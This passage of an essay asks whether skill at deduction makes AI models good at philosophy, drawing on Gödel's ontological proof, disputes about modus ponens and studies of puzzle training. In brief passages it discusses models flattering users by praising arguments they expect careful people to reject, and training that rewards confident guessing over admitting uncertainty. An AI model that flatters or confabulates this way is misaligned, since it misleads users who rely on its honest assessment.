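A valid argument can come close to settling a question when it has few premises and almost everybody accepts them. By the same bound, if an argument has two premises and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 98% certain. One philosophical example is an argument against the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge mentioned earlier. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The belief is true and the person has good reason for it, so the analysis implies that it is knowledge. Most philosophers are very confident that it is not, and therefore reject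 the analysis.

### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

Computers have checked the logician Kurt Gödel's famous ontological argument in great detail. According to Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a brief sketch of it in 1970, and Scott soon presented a slightly changed version at a seminar.

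The argument concerns "positive" properties, which Gödel did not define at length. A God-like being is one that has all of them. Scott's version has five axioms:

1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that property is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
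5. Necessary existence is positive.

The proof begins by showing that every positive property is possible, meaning that something could have it. Nothing could have an impossible property, so an impossible property necessarily implies every property, including its own negation. If an impossible property were positive, axiom 2 would make its negation positive too, contradicting axiom 1. Being God-like is positive, so a God-like being is possible. Such a being would have every positive property, including necessary existence, so it is possible that a God-like being exists necessarily. In S5, the logic of possibility and necessity usually used for this argument, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. So a God-like being necessarily exists.

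In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo encoded this version and ran several programs on it. One program showed that the axioms are consistent. Theorem provers confirmed the main steps, although at the time they could not prove the final theorem from the axioms without the intermediate results. The provers also showed that a weaker logic than S5 is enough, which answers the objection several philosophers had made to the argument's use of S5.

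The programs also found a contradiction in Gödel's own axioms of 1970. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody had noticed it until the prover Leo-II detected it in 2013. The fault is in how Gödel defines an essence of a thing, which is a property that necessarily implies all the thing's other properties. He counts a thing as existing necessarily if something must have each of its essences, but the definition in the 1970 manuscript does not require the thing to have its own essence.

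Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property necessarily implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. Anything could then exist necessarily only if something were not identical to itself, so necessary existence is impossible. But in the argument necessary existence is also positive, and every positive property is possible, which is a contradiction. Scott's version avoids it because he had added the missing requirement, which seemed natural, without knowing that the argument needed it.

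Scott's version has a different problem. Its axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result called modal collapse. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) reports that Jordan Howard Sobel had already noted this. For example, suppose it is raining, and consider the property of being such that it is raining. Everything has this property when it rains, and nothing has it when it doesn't. The axioms make this property positive exactly when it is raining. By axiom 4, a positive property is necessarily positive, so it is necessarily raining. If the axioms are true, nothing could have been otherwise, which some people see as a threat to free will.

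Most philosophers regard modal collapse as a serious objection, but Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel may have wanted it. For someone who is sure the weather could have been different, the proof of modal collapse is a reason to reject Gödel's axioms. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each showed that changing the axioms can avoid the collapse.

Deduction can make further progress on such disputes. Two philosophers, Odifreddi and Gomes, claimed that modal collapse follows for any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Benzmüller refuted one reading of this claim with a model that contains a single God-like being and two possible worlds. In this model, a property is positive in a world if the being has it there. The positive properties have the required structure in each world, but a statement can be true in one world and false in the other, so there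 is no collapse. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the result, and Anthropic's Claude helped prepare the formal version.

Benzmüller also proved that, given the ultrafilter structure, modal collapse is equivalent to axiom 4. If Odifreddi and Gomes meant that the structure is the same in every world, they had already included axiom 4, and their claim is correct for Gödel's notion of a positive property. Benzmüller concludes that the remaining disagreement is about whether axiom 4 should count as part of the structure, not about a theorem. Koons calls that axiom "unexceptionable" in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof*, but anyone who rejects modal collapse now has a reason to examine the axiom more carefully.

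None of this has settled whether God exists. The provers showed that the conclusion follows from the axioms and that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. Someone might doubt that necessary existence is a positive property, or that properties divide into positive and negative ones. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write that critical discussion of the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

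### A disputed rule of logic

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on which arguments are valid. Philosophers sometimes disagree about that too, even for modus ponens. Vann McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, uses the American presidential election of 1980. Shortly before it, polls had Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. Another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. Consider this argument:

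- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.
- So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

The first premise is certain, because only two Republicans were in the race. The second was likely. But the conclusion seems wrong, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won.

Suppose, for illustration, that Reagan's chance of winning was 70%, Carter's 29% and Anderson's 1%. The premises then have uncertainties of 0 and 0.29, so if the argument is valid, Adams's bound makes its conclusion at least 71% likely. But in the cases where Reagan loses, Anderson wins only one time in thirty, which suggests that we should be only about 3% confident in the conclusion.

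One can save modus ponens by reading "if" as first-order logic does, so that an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which is 71% likely. But this reading makes other bad arguments valid. In an example from Adams's *Logic of Conditionals* (1965), "John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane" would imply that if he does not arrive on that plane, he will arrive on the 11 o'clock one. McGee instead proposes that modus ponens can fail when the conclusion is itself an "if" sentence, which would leave most everyday uses of the rule unaffected.

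A proof checker cannot resolve this dispute. Modus ponens holds for Lean's "if" because of how Lean's designers defined it, but the dispute is about whether the English word works the same way. Other rules are disputed too. Tanaka explains that paraconsistent logicians deny that every statement follows from a contradiction, the principle that made FOLIO's contradictory stories impossible to grade. These disputes affect only a small part of ordinary argument, but where they do, people have to weigh the drawbacks of competing views.

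### What deduction contributes to philosophy

Some philosophers have expected much more from deduction. Gottfried Leibniz hoped for a formal language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. He wrote, in a remark that Benzmüller and Scott quote, that it would let people reason "in metaphysics and morals in much the same way as in geometry". Few philosophers now expect that, but some think careless logic causes a lot of bad philosophy. Timothy Williamson complains in *Must Do Better* (2006) that philosophers are often too vague for anyone to tell what follows from their claims, and he recommends more use of formal methods.

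The history of Gödel's argument gives this view some support. Many able people read the 1970 axioms without noticing that they contradict each other, and good judgment about the individual axioms would not have made up for that oversight. Few results in philosophy are as final as this type of refutation, since the 1970 axioms can't all be true whatever one thinks about God.

Deduction also reveals premises that an argument needs but does not state clearly. One of Gödel's original axioms is that if two properties are positive, having both is positive. A footnote extends this to any number of properties. Benzmüller proved that without the footnote, the other axioms do not imply that a God-like being is even possible. In the model that shows this, the individuals are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the positive properties include being greater than 5, being greater than 6, and so on without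 end. For any two of these properties, some number has both, but no number has them all. Critics of the argument can now ask whether there is any reason to accept the footnote.

A valid argument can also show what a view commits people to. Suppose someone avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that some number of wonderful days is better than any number of dull ones. We can list types of day from wonderful to dull, so that each differs from the next by no more than a pinprick. Gustaf Arrhenius showed that the list must then contain two neighbouring types where some number of the better days outweighs any number of the slightly worse ones.

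To prove this, we assume there is no such pair. Then for any number of days of one type, some number of days of the next type is at least as good. Going down the list one type at a time, we eventually reach a number of dull days at least as good as the wonderful ones, which contradicts the original view.

Someone who holds the original view must either accept that a pinprick can make this difference or reject a step of the proof. The proof assumes that if one collection of days is not better than another, the other is at least as good. Parfit's claim that many comparisons are imprecise would give them a reason to reject that assumption. Arrhenius's result leaves the question open, but it shows which assumption people need to argue about.

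Much philosophical work is therefore deductive. The proof of the mere addition paradox takes only three sentences, but many of the objections to the proposed solutions are deductions too, such as the one about ten tormented people. Once the meanings are clear, deciding whether some claims are consistent, or whether one theory implies another, can require little besides deduction. Deduction helps much less when several consistent views remain and each has an unwelcome consequence, because someone then has to decide, for example, whether giving up Transitivity is worse than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

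Philosophical judgment, as used here, mainly means making such comparisons well, so premise 4a is false as a general claim. Good judgment still requires deduction, because someone who misunderstands what a view implies will weigh the wrong drawbacks. But a reasoner could work out every drawback correctly and still choose badly among the views that remain.

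## Arguments that philosophical judgment follows from deductive skill, and the replies

According to premise 4b, deductive skill and philosophical judgment both come from one general ability. Similarly, people who run fast can usually also cycle fast because both depend on the heart and lungs, although running is not part of cycling.

Premise 4b can't be true of every system. RoBERTa was nearly perfect on RuleTaker after training on similar questions, but it would have been useless on questions about free will. A score is a sign of general ability only if general ability produced it. The premise is therefore most plausible for broadly trained models, which became good at logic while also becoming good at many other things.

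### The analogy with human evolution

Humans are the best example of a system that can do philosophy although nothing selected it for that purpose. The argument that Bentham's Bulldog builds on this goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, not true beliefs about philosophy.
2. People nevertheless know the answers to some philosophical questions.
3. So selection for other abilities can produce philosophical ability as a by-product.
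4. Training an AI on other tasks is similar enough to have the same effect.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The research group Epoch AI explains that natural selection finely optimizes only abilities that are old in evolutionary terms. Even a very valuable trait, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become dominant, and philosophy has existed for only about a hundred human generations.

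One objection to using Premise 2 is that moral truths may depend on human attitudes. People would then naturally have some insight into them, while a different kind of mind might have none. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human attitudes do not determine whether God exists or whether time really passes. But philosophers still disagree about both questions, so it is unclear that anyone knows the answers. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a better example, which is that nearly everyone knows the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age, though no experiment could prove it.

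Another objection is that some philosophical insight may require consciousness. A system that has never felt pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. The second answer is that, if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. Neither answer helps premise 4b much, because a judgment that a model learned from human writing did not come from its skill at reasoning.

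The weakest step in the argument is from evolution to training. Human ancestors had to find food, raise children, form alliances and work out who was lying to them, and logic puzzles exercise few of the abilities this took. People also had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote philosophy down. To develop it, they needed writing, teachers and critics as well as intelligence. A language model gets the results of all that from its training text, so the text is again part of the explanation for any philosophical ability it has. The analogy therefore gives much more reason to expect philosophical ability from broad training than from practice at deduction.

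Bentham's Bulldog is also cautious, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

### Choosing methods by their results on checkable questions

Shulman proposes applying general reasoning ability to philosophy by first finding out which ways of reasoning work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he says he expects AI to extend expert advice into areas that people now treat as matters of subjective judgment, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. He thinks progress on such questions is possible because some people already do better at them than others. One can tell who forecast better by waiting for the outcome, but judging who did better in philosophy requires some other method.

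In the version that Bentham's Bulldog reports, the competing AIs have different "epistemic constitutions", which are policies for forming beliefs. They might differ in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and in how much fit with the data they will give up for a simpler theory. The proposal assumes that the policies that do best on checkable questions also work in philosophy.

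That assumption is doubtful. Suppose the winning AI strongly prefers simple theories, and this preference helped it in physics. In ethics, the same preference would lead it to favour utilitarianism, which has one principle, over a theory with a dozen separate duties. But whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics is an open philosophical question that success in physics doesn't settle.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right methods may differ between subjects, and that good methods may fail without the right starting intuitions, but replies that if AIs with an excellent record elsewhere cannot do philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident in an AI's philosophical answers. Developers could also combine several of the best policies, so that the quirks of any one matter less. They might also test the policies on philosophical cases with a fairly secure verdict, such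 as the stopped clock that happens to show the right time. This would probably be an improvement, though developers would no longer be selecting policies by checkable answers alone.

Even if the proposal works, logic tests would contribute little to it. The policies differ in how they weigh intuitions, simplicity and evidence. A logic puzzle requires no such weighing, so any sensible policy gives the same answer to whether Karl has the dog. Tests in forecasting and science would separate good policies from bad ones much better, so Shulman's reasoning supports inferring philosophical judgment from success across many subjects, not from a near-perfect score in deduction.

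### Ability and the disposition to use it

Carlsmith is also optimistic about capability, for a simpler reason. He thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably acquire the capability by default, because an AI that is better than humans at everything is better at philosophy too. A superintelligence would be able to work out, for example, how humans would extend their ethics to a new dilemma about manipulation.

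This is close to being true by definition, and it doesn't settle the order in which abilities develop. Carlsmith notes that philosophical skill might come late unless special effort goes into it, because it may need specialized data and a lot of tedious work. A model that has mastered deduction could therefore still be poor at philosophy. But Carlsmith also lists logic and mathematics among the abilities that philosophy draws on, and thinks training in them is plausibly relevant.

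He worries more about the model's disposition. If its training rewarded agreement with users, a model might praise an argument that a user seems to like, even when it can predict that careful people would reject the argument after thinking it over. A test of deduction would probably not reveal this, because users seldom have a preferred answer to a logic puzzle.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a poor result on a test of philosophical judgment, because the model may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. If it has the ability, clear instructions or a few good examples should improve its performance quickly.

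### Consistent beliefs with bad starting points

Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that careful reflection makes beliefs consistent without making them true. Suppose someone believes that pain is bad whoever feels it, that fish feel pain, and that a fish's pain isn't bad. A good reasoner will notice the conflict, but logic doesn't determine which belief to drop. A reasoner who is surest that a fish's pain isn't bad might replace the general principle with the principle that only human pain is bad, and then conclude that a dog's pain doesn't matter either. Better deduction can therefore spread a mistake, whereas a less logical person might have ignored the conflict and gone on caring about dogs.

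Deductive skill can help correct a mistaken intuition if the mistake conflicts with enough other beliefs. Suppose five of someone's intuitions bear on a question, and each has an independent 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The majority will then be right about 84% of the time. But if all five come from the same bias, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is no more reliable than a single intuition. Making beliefs consistent therefore removes independent errors much better than shared ones. A language model may have many shared errors, because it learned its intuitions from people who made the same errors.

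Bentham's Bulldog replies that human reasoning can't rely on consistency alone. The theory that the universe is five minutes old is consistent, yet people know it is false, so they must also have some sense of what is plausible. The training that makes an AI accurate in other subjects might give it the same sense. An AI might even have better intuitions than people. For example, people tend to neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence might not have that weakness.

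This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI can never get beyond consistency. It gives less support to premise 4b, because logic tests don't measure a sense of plausibility. Someone without it could still deduce that the orange is a musical instrument. The reply supports 4b only if this sense tends to improve along with deduction, which is the point in dispute.

### Why philosophy might lag behind checkable skills

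The research organization Forethought introduces Wei Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and for long-standing contributions to decision theory and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai holds that AI abilities are skewed towards short tasks with easily verified answers, even more than human abilities are, and that models are worse at philosophy than people. So reports *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an online essay. One can set out the case for such a skew like this:

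1. Training improves a skill most where someone can cheaply check the results.
2. Nobody can cheaply check philosophical judgment.
3. Philosophical judgment relies on methods of its own, so skill at checkable tasks does not bring it along.
4. So AI will be worse at philosophy than at logic, mathematics and coding.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If premise 4b were true, a model could become a good philosopher without philosophical training, and a lack of feedback would hardly matter.

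Dai thinks philosophy is different mainly because people can state the rules of mathematical proof but have nothing comparable for philosophy. He compares a philosophical debate to a tree, in which each argument branches into objections and each objection into replies. If every move has five possible answers, there are 390,625 lines of debate after eight moves. Nobody can read them all, so philosophers need judgment to decide which branches to follow. Even those who have read the same branches reach different conclusions. Deductive skill helps a model extend the tree much more than it helps the model choose where to look or when to stop.

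Dai also has the impression that most cryptographers are not particularly good philosophers, even though they have to be intelligent and careful. This is weak evidence, since most cryptographers have never tried very hard to do philosophy, and several people, including Dai, have worked seriously on both. A fairer test would compare cryptographers with other people who have had as little practice at philosophy.

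Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) supports part of the case. It contrasts understanding the world, which includes forecasting, strategy and philosophy, with building technology. Builders usually get better feedback, can make more precise mathematical models, can divide their problems more neatly into parts, and have less trouble with political bias. All four differences have exceptions, but Forethought thinks they hold often enough to affect which methods work best. Logic puzzles resemble building technology in all four respects.

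Timothy Williamson, by contrast, regards philosophy as one science among others, differing from them no more than they differ from one another. Mathematics, like philosophy, has no experiments. If Williamson is right, a model that learned to reason well in mathematics, physics and history might need no special method for philosophy, and a large and lasting gap in philosophical ability would be more surprising.

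Another reply appeals to the record of AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This suggests that a fairly vague skill improved quickly. It doesn't show that models have better research judgment than people, because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

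But the judge in that test knew what had happened later in the session, whereas no later events show whether a philosophical argument was a waste of time. Anthropic also admits that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Its results are good evidence that skills can improve without an exact answer key, but weaker evidence about skills for which nobody ever learns the outcome.

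Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) warns against assuming that AI will only get better at what it already does, since it has rapidly gained new skills in the past few years. That is a good reason not to treat a current weakness in philosophy as permanent, but models could improve at philosophy every year and remain much further behind in it than in logic.

AI companies' spending hints that skill at one checkable task does not carry over easily to others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training exercises for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If skill did carry over easily, much of this would be unnecessary. But direct training may be cheaper than waiting for a general ability to improve, and it is compatible with a modest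 amount of carry-over.

### Whether training on right answers narrows thinking

A more pessimistic hypothesis is that the training that produces high logic scores makes models worse at open questions. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that a version of a model saved before the heaviest training on verifiable answers might be better at philosophy than the final version.

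One proposed mechanism is a loss of variety. The essay describes experiments in which trained models did better than their untrained versions on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems when both had many attempts. For example, suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while a trained one always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model is far ahead with one attempt per problem, but with a hundred attempts the untrained model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained one still solves 80%. Losing variety could matter in philosophy because a neglected idea may be worth more than another polished version of a familiar one.

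Researchers dispute this finding, and some report that longer and better-controlled training increases the number of problems a model can solve. The essay also points out that variety falls at other stages of training, that part of the fall is just the loss of bad answers, and that different prompts can restore some of the variety. Most measurements count different words and phrasings, and a model with fewer phrasings may have just as many ideas.

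The other mechanism is that scoring can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% confident. The essay gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1.

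In philosophy, the worry is that such a model will also give settled answers to unsettled questions. Asked which moral theory is correct, it might pick one and defend it, when a better answer would be that nobody knows or that the question should be split into parts. The essay's author has found no measurements of this. Some of the logic results are evidence against a general habit of overconfidence, since the models in *Prove What You Can* answered "uncertain" too often. But "uncertain" was one of the permitted answers there, and a model can be good at choosing it from a list and still fail to point out, unprompted, that a question is confused.

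The same training probably helps philosophy in other ways. The essay acknowledges that research involves holding a long argument together and checking its steps, and that reasoning models do this much better than their predecessors. It suggests using one model to generate ideas and another to attack them. If that worked best, deductive skill would be valuable in philosophy without being evidence of philosophical judgment as a whole.

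### Philosophy that is specific to humans

All of this assumes that it is possible to get better at philosophy in general. Carlsmith doubts this about ethics. For example, people can extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable, and perhaps none of these ways is objectively correct. They may still care a great deal that an AI extends those practices the way they would, even though they can't say exactly what that way is.

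Carlsmith expects that different alien species would reach similar methods for predicting whether a new technology is safe, because bad methods lead to bad predictions. There may be no similar pressure on them to reach the same ethics. If so, teaching an AI philosophy might be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a culture. Practice with proofs would not be enough, since proofs don't show which of several consistent moral outlooks humans would prefer.

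A defender of 4b can answer that models have already learned a great deal about human culture from human writing. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if moral truth depends on what people would value under certain conditions, an AI should find it easier to discover, because we can in principle check what people would value. A general ability might also help with this learning, as a bright newcomer to a country picks up its customs faster. Carlsmith's point therefore doesn't refute 4b, but it means that the general ability would have to include skill at learning how people think. Deduction tests are poorly suited to measuring that skill, because they require test-takers to ignore everything outside the premises.

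### What the arguments predict

Two types of experiment can help decide between these arguments. Researchers can train a model on logic puzzles and test whether it gets better at judging philosophical arguments. They can also let a model think for longer and compare how much this improves its judgment of philosophical arguments with how much it improves its logic. Most of the writers above don't describe such experiments, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

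| Argument | Effect of puzzle training on judging arguments | Effect of extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution analogy | Some improvement, especially if the puzzles are varied | Similar help with arguments and logic |
| Reasoning yields only consistency | Better at spotting contradictions, no better at choosing premises | Models with different starting points still disagree |
| Dai's skew | Little improvement | Much more help with logic |
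| Narrowing | None, or a decline on confused questions | Little help where the model settles on an answer too early |
| Human-specific philosophy | Little improvement without human examples | Helps only if the model already knows how people reason |

Shulman's proposal implies instead that the ways of reasoning that work best in forecasting and science will also work best for judging arguments. Carlsmith's distinction suggests that instructions and examples could matter as much as further training in logic.

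A positive result from puzzle training would be more informative than a negative one. If a model practised only on knights and knaves puzzles and then became better at judging arguments about free will, a shared ability would be a natural explanation, provided the same amount of training on something unrelated didn't have the same effect. If it didn't improve, the practice might have taught it tricks for puzzles without strengthening any general ability, and 4b could still be true. Finding that models with high logic scores judge arguments well would show less than either result, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

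Researchers could test the narrowing hypothesis by comparing the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same openly available model. The comparison would be imperfect because developers mix different kinds of training, and even a version saved before any reinforcement learning may have learned to imitate the written reasoning of models trained with it.

A fair comparison of how much extended thinking helps with formal logic and with judging philosophical arguments also has to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, because the two tasks have different ceilings. GPT-5.4's score on QMFOL rose from 60.3% with reasoning off to 97.4% with it on, which is about 93% of the possible improvement. Experts disagree about philosophical arguments, so even an excellent judge can't match all of their ratings. Suppose a model's agreement with experts rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on some scale,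 and the highest achievable agreement is 0.7. That rise is half of what was possible, though it looks small beside the one in logic. Making this comparison requires first estimating the ceiling for philosophical arguments from how far the experts agree with one another.

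## Whether training in logic improves other reasoning, in models and in people

If premise 4b is true, practice at deduction should improve other reasoning too. Researchers can test this directly by training a small model only on puzzles and then evaluating it on other tasks. Such training has helped with other puzzles and with mathematics, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

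### From one puzzle to another

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, on stories that list some constraints and ask whether all of them can hold at once. The model learned to write programs that pass the constraints to a solver, and its accuracy on new stories rose from 14% to 97%. Part of that rise came from better formatting, since fewer than a fifth of the untrained model's responses contained an answer the grader could read.

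The trained model also got 59.9% right on Enigmata, which has 36 other types of puzzle, up from 33.9% before training. Another copy, which practised on the same stories with access to tools but without special training in solvers, got 47.9%. Nearly half of the gain therefore seems to come from using solvers well, which helps with any puzzle that has exact rules but not with a question about free will.

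Gains from training on one kind of puzzle can also carry over unevenly to other kinds. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained a model with three billion parameters on logic tasks alone. Its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 24.9% on pattern recognition and from 19.8% to 28.9% on problems about networks. It rose only from 13.5% to 16.4% on algorithms, and fell slightly on games, from 8.4% to 7.6%.

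### From puzzles to mathematics

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject, and tested each copy on four subjects. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table gives accuracy in percent at the start and end of training.

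| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and Knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Other puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Practice at Knights and Knaves improved the mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as practice at mathematics did. But practice at science and at the other puzzles also improved it, by 21 and 18 points, so the gain is not good evidence that deduction practice in particular builds a general ability. Knights and Knaves practice also barely helped with the other puzzles, which seem much closer to it than algebra is, though those puzzles may just have been too hard for such a small model.

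The GPQA column is even less impressive than it looks, because each question has four options and the model trained on Knights and Knaves finished below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have learned little except to state an answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, another study from 2026, reports this problem in its own results. Its first stage of training raised a model's score on MATH-500 from 13% to 55%, largely because the untrained model had not followed the answer template. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems where the untrained model already formatted its answers correctly, the full training raised accuracy only from 83% to 88%.

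Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, so practice at almost anything could bring out mathematical ability it already had. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained models on six subjects separately. Mathematics, coding and science improved after practice in other subjects, but logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will do mostly did not. Practice in other subjects raised scores on hard tests much less than on easy ones.

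Those researchers also tested models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science. These scored about 1% or less on new ZebraLogic-style puzzles, while a model of similar size trained on all six subjects scored 39%. Formatting may explain some of the gap, but skill at mathematics did not make the other teams' models good at logic grids.

If practice at puzzles brings out abilities that models acquired in pretraining, it might also bring out philosophical ability, because models have read a great deal of philosophy. But a logic score would not measure how much philosophical ability they had acquired.

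Training on a wider variety of puzzles might help more. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven types of puzzle, including sudoku, Knights and Knaves, and zebra puzzles like those in ZebraLogic. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on a single type usually helped less, and training on zebra puzzles alone lowered the average slightly.

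The average hides how uneven the improvement was:

| Test | Before (%) | After all seven puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao 2024 | 33.0 | 47.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| MATH | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5 | 24.3 |

The three large gains are on the three smallest tests. AIME has 30 problems and this AMC set has 40, so the gains amount to two more problems solved on AIME and three more on AMC. On the four larger tests, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. These scores are weak evidence for Wong and colleagues' conclusion that puzzles teach reusable habits, such as eliminating impossible options and checking that a solution is consistent, though the conclusion may be correct.

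### Solving a problem once in many attempts

The most striking result on puzzles and mathematics uses a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over the problems in a test. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Researchers use pass@k to see which problems a model can solve at all, and pass@1 to measure how often it is right on a single attempt.

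Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four types of grid puzzle and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. The model first learned to imitate a stronger DeepSeek model's written puzzle solutions, then practised with automatic checking. The researchers tried two versions of the practice stage, one of which gave a bonus for correct solutions that used unusual reasoning.

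| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5 | 16 |
| After imitation | 2.7 | 23 |
| After imitation and ordinary practice | 2.8 | 29 |
| After imitation and practice with the bonus | 3.2 | 36 |

To find out what had carried over, the researchers had a program label each passage of the model's reasoning by type, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Before training, the model's attempts at the mathematics problems contained almost no checking, hypotheses or backtracking. After it imitated the puzzle solutions, its attempts averaged four checks and two hypotheses. Ordinary practice then produced longer runs of computing and checking. It also cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, though the bonus restored much of both.

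On this account, the model learned problem-solving habits from the puzzles and applied them to mathematics it already knew. Those habits could plausibly help in philosophy, where it is often useful to try out a principle and abandon it. But the solutions it imitated came from a model with broad training in reasoning, so the habits may have come from that training rather than from the puzzles. The evidence that backtracking caused the last improvement is also weak. On the problems that only the model with the bonus solved, just three of its 24 successful attempts showed the relevant pattern.

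The gain in pass@32 would also be hard to use in philosophy. Someone with a reliable checker can generate 32 answers to a mathematics problem and keep the correct one. Choosing among 32 answers to a question about free will requires the judgment that the model was supposed to supply. On a single attempt, the best version still failed about 97% of the time.

Training can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, which is relevant to the hypothesis that training on right answers narrows a model's thinking. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, pass@1 often rose while pass@1024 fell. Both rose on one planning task that the untrained model rarely solved. The researchers also sorted one model's solutions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of distinct strategies in 16 attempts at a question from 3.24 to 2.66, but about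 one in eight of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the untrained model's attempts.

The paper explains these results with a simplified mathematical model in which an AI picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that succeed on the practice problems more likely to be used on similar new problems, and other strategies less likely. This helps if the new problem needs a favoured strategy and hurts if it needs one that the practice never rewarded. Training on logic puzzles, for instance, never rewards a model for asking whether the question rests on a confusion.

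### Law, medicine and finance

Unlike mathematics, philosophical arguments rely on disputed premises and words with several meanings. Legal and financial questions share some of these difficulties, so they are a somewhat closer test than mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models improved by an average of 2.9 points on subjects like those in their training but got 3.2 points worse on other subjects.

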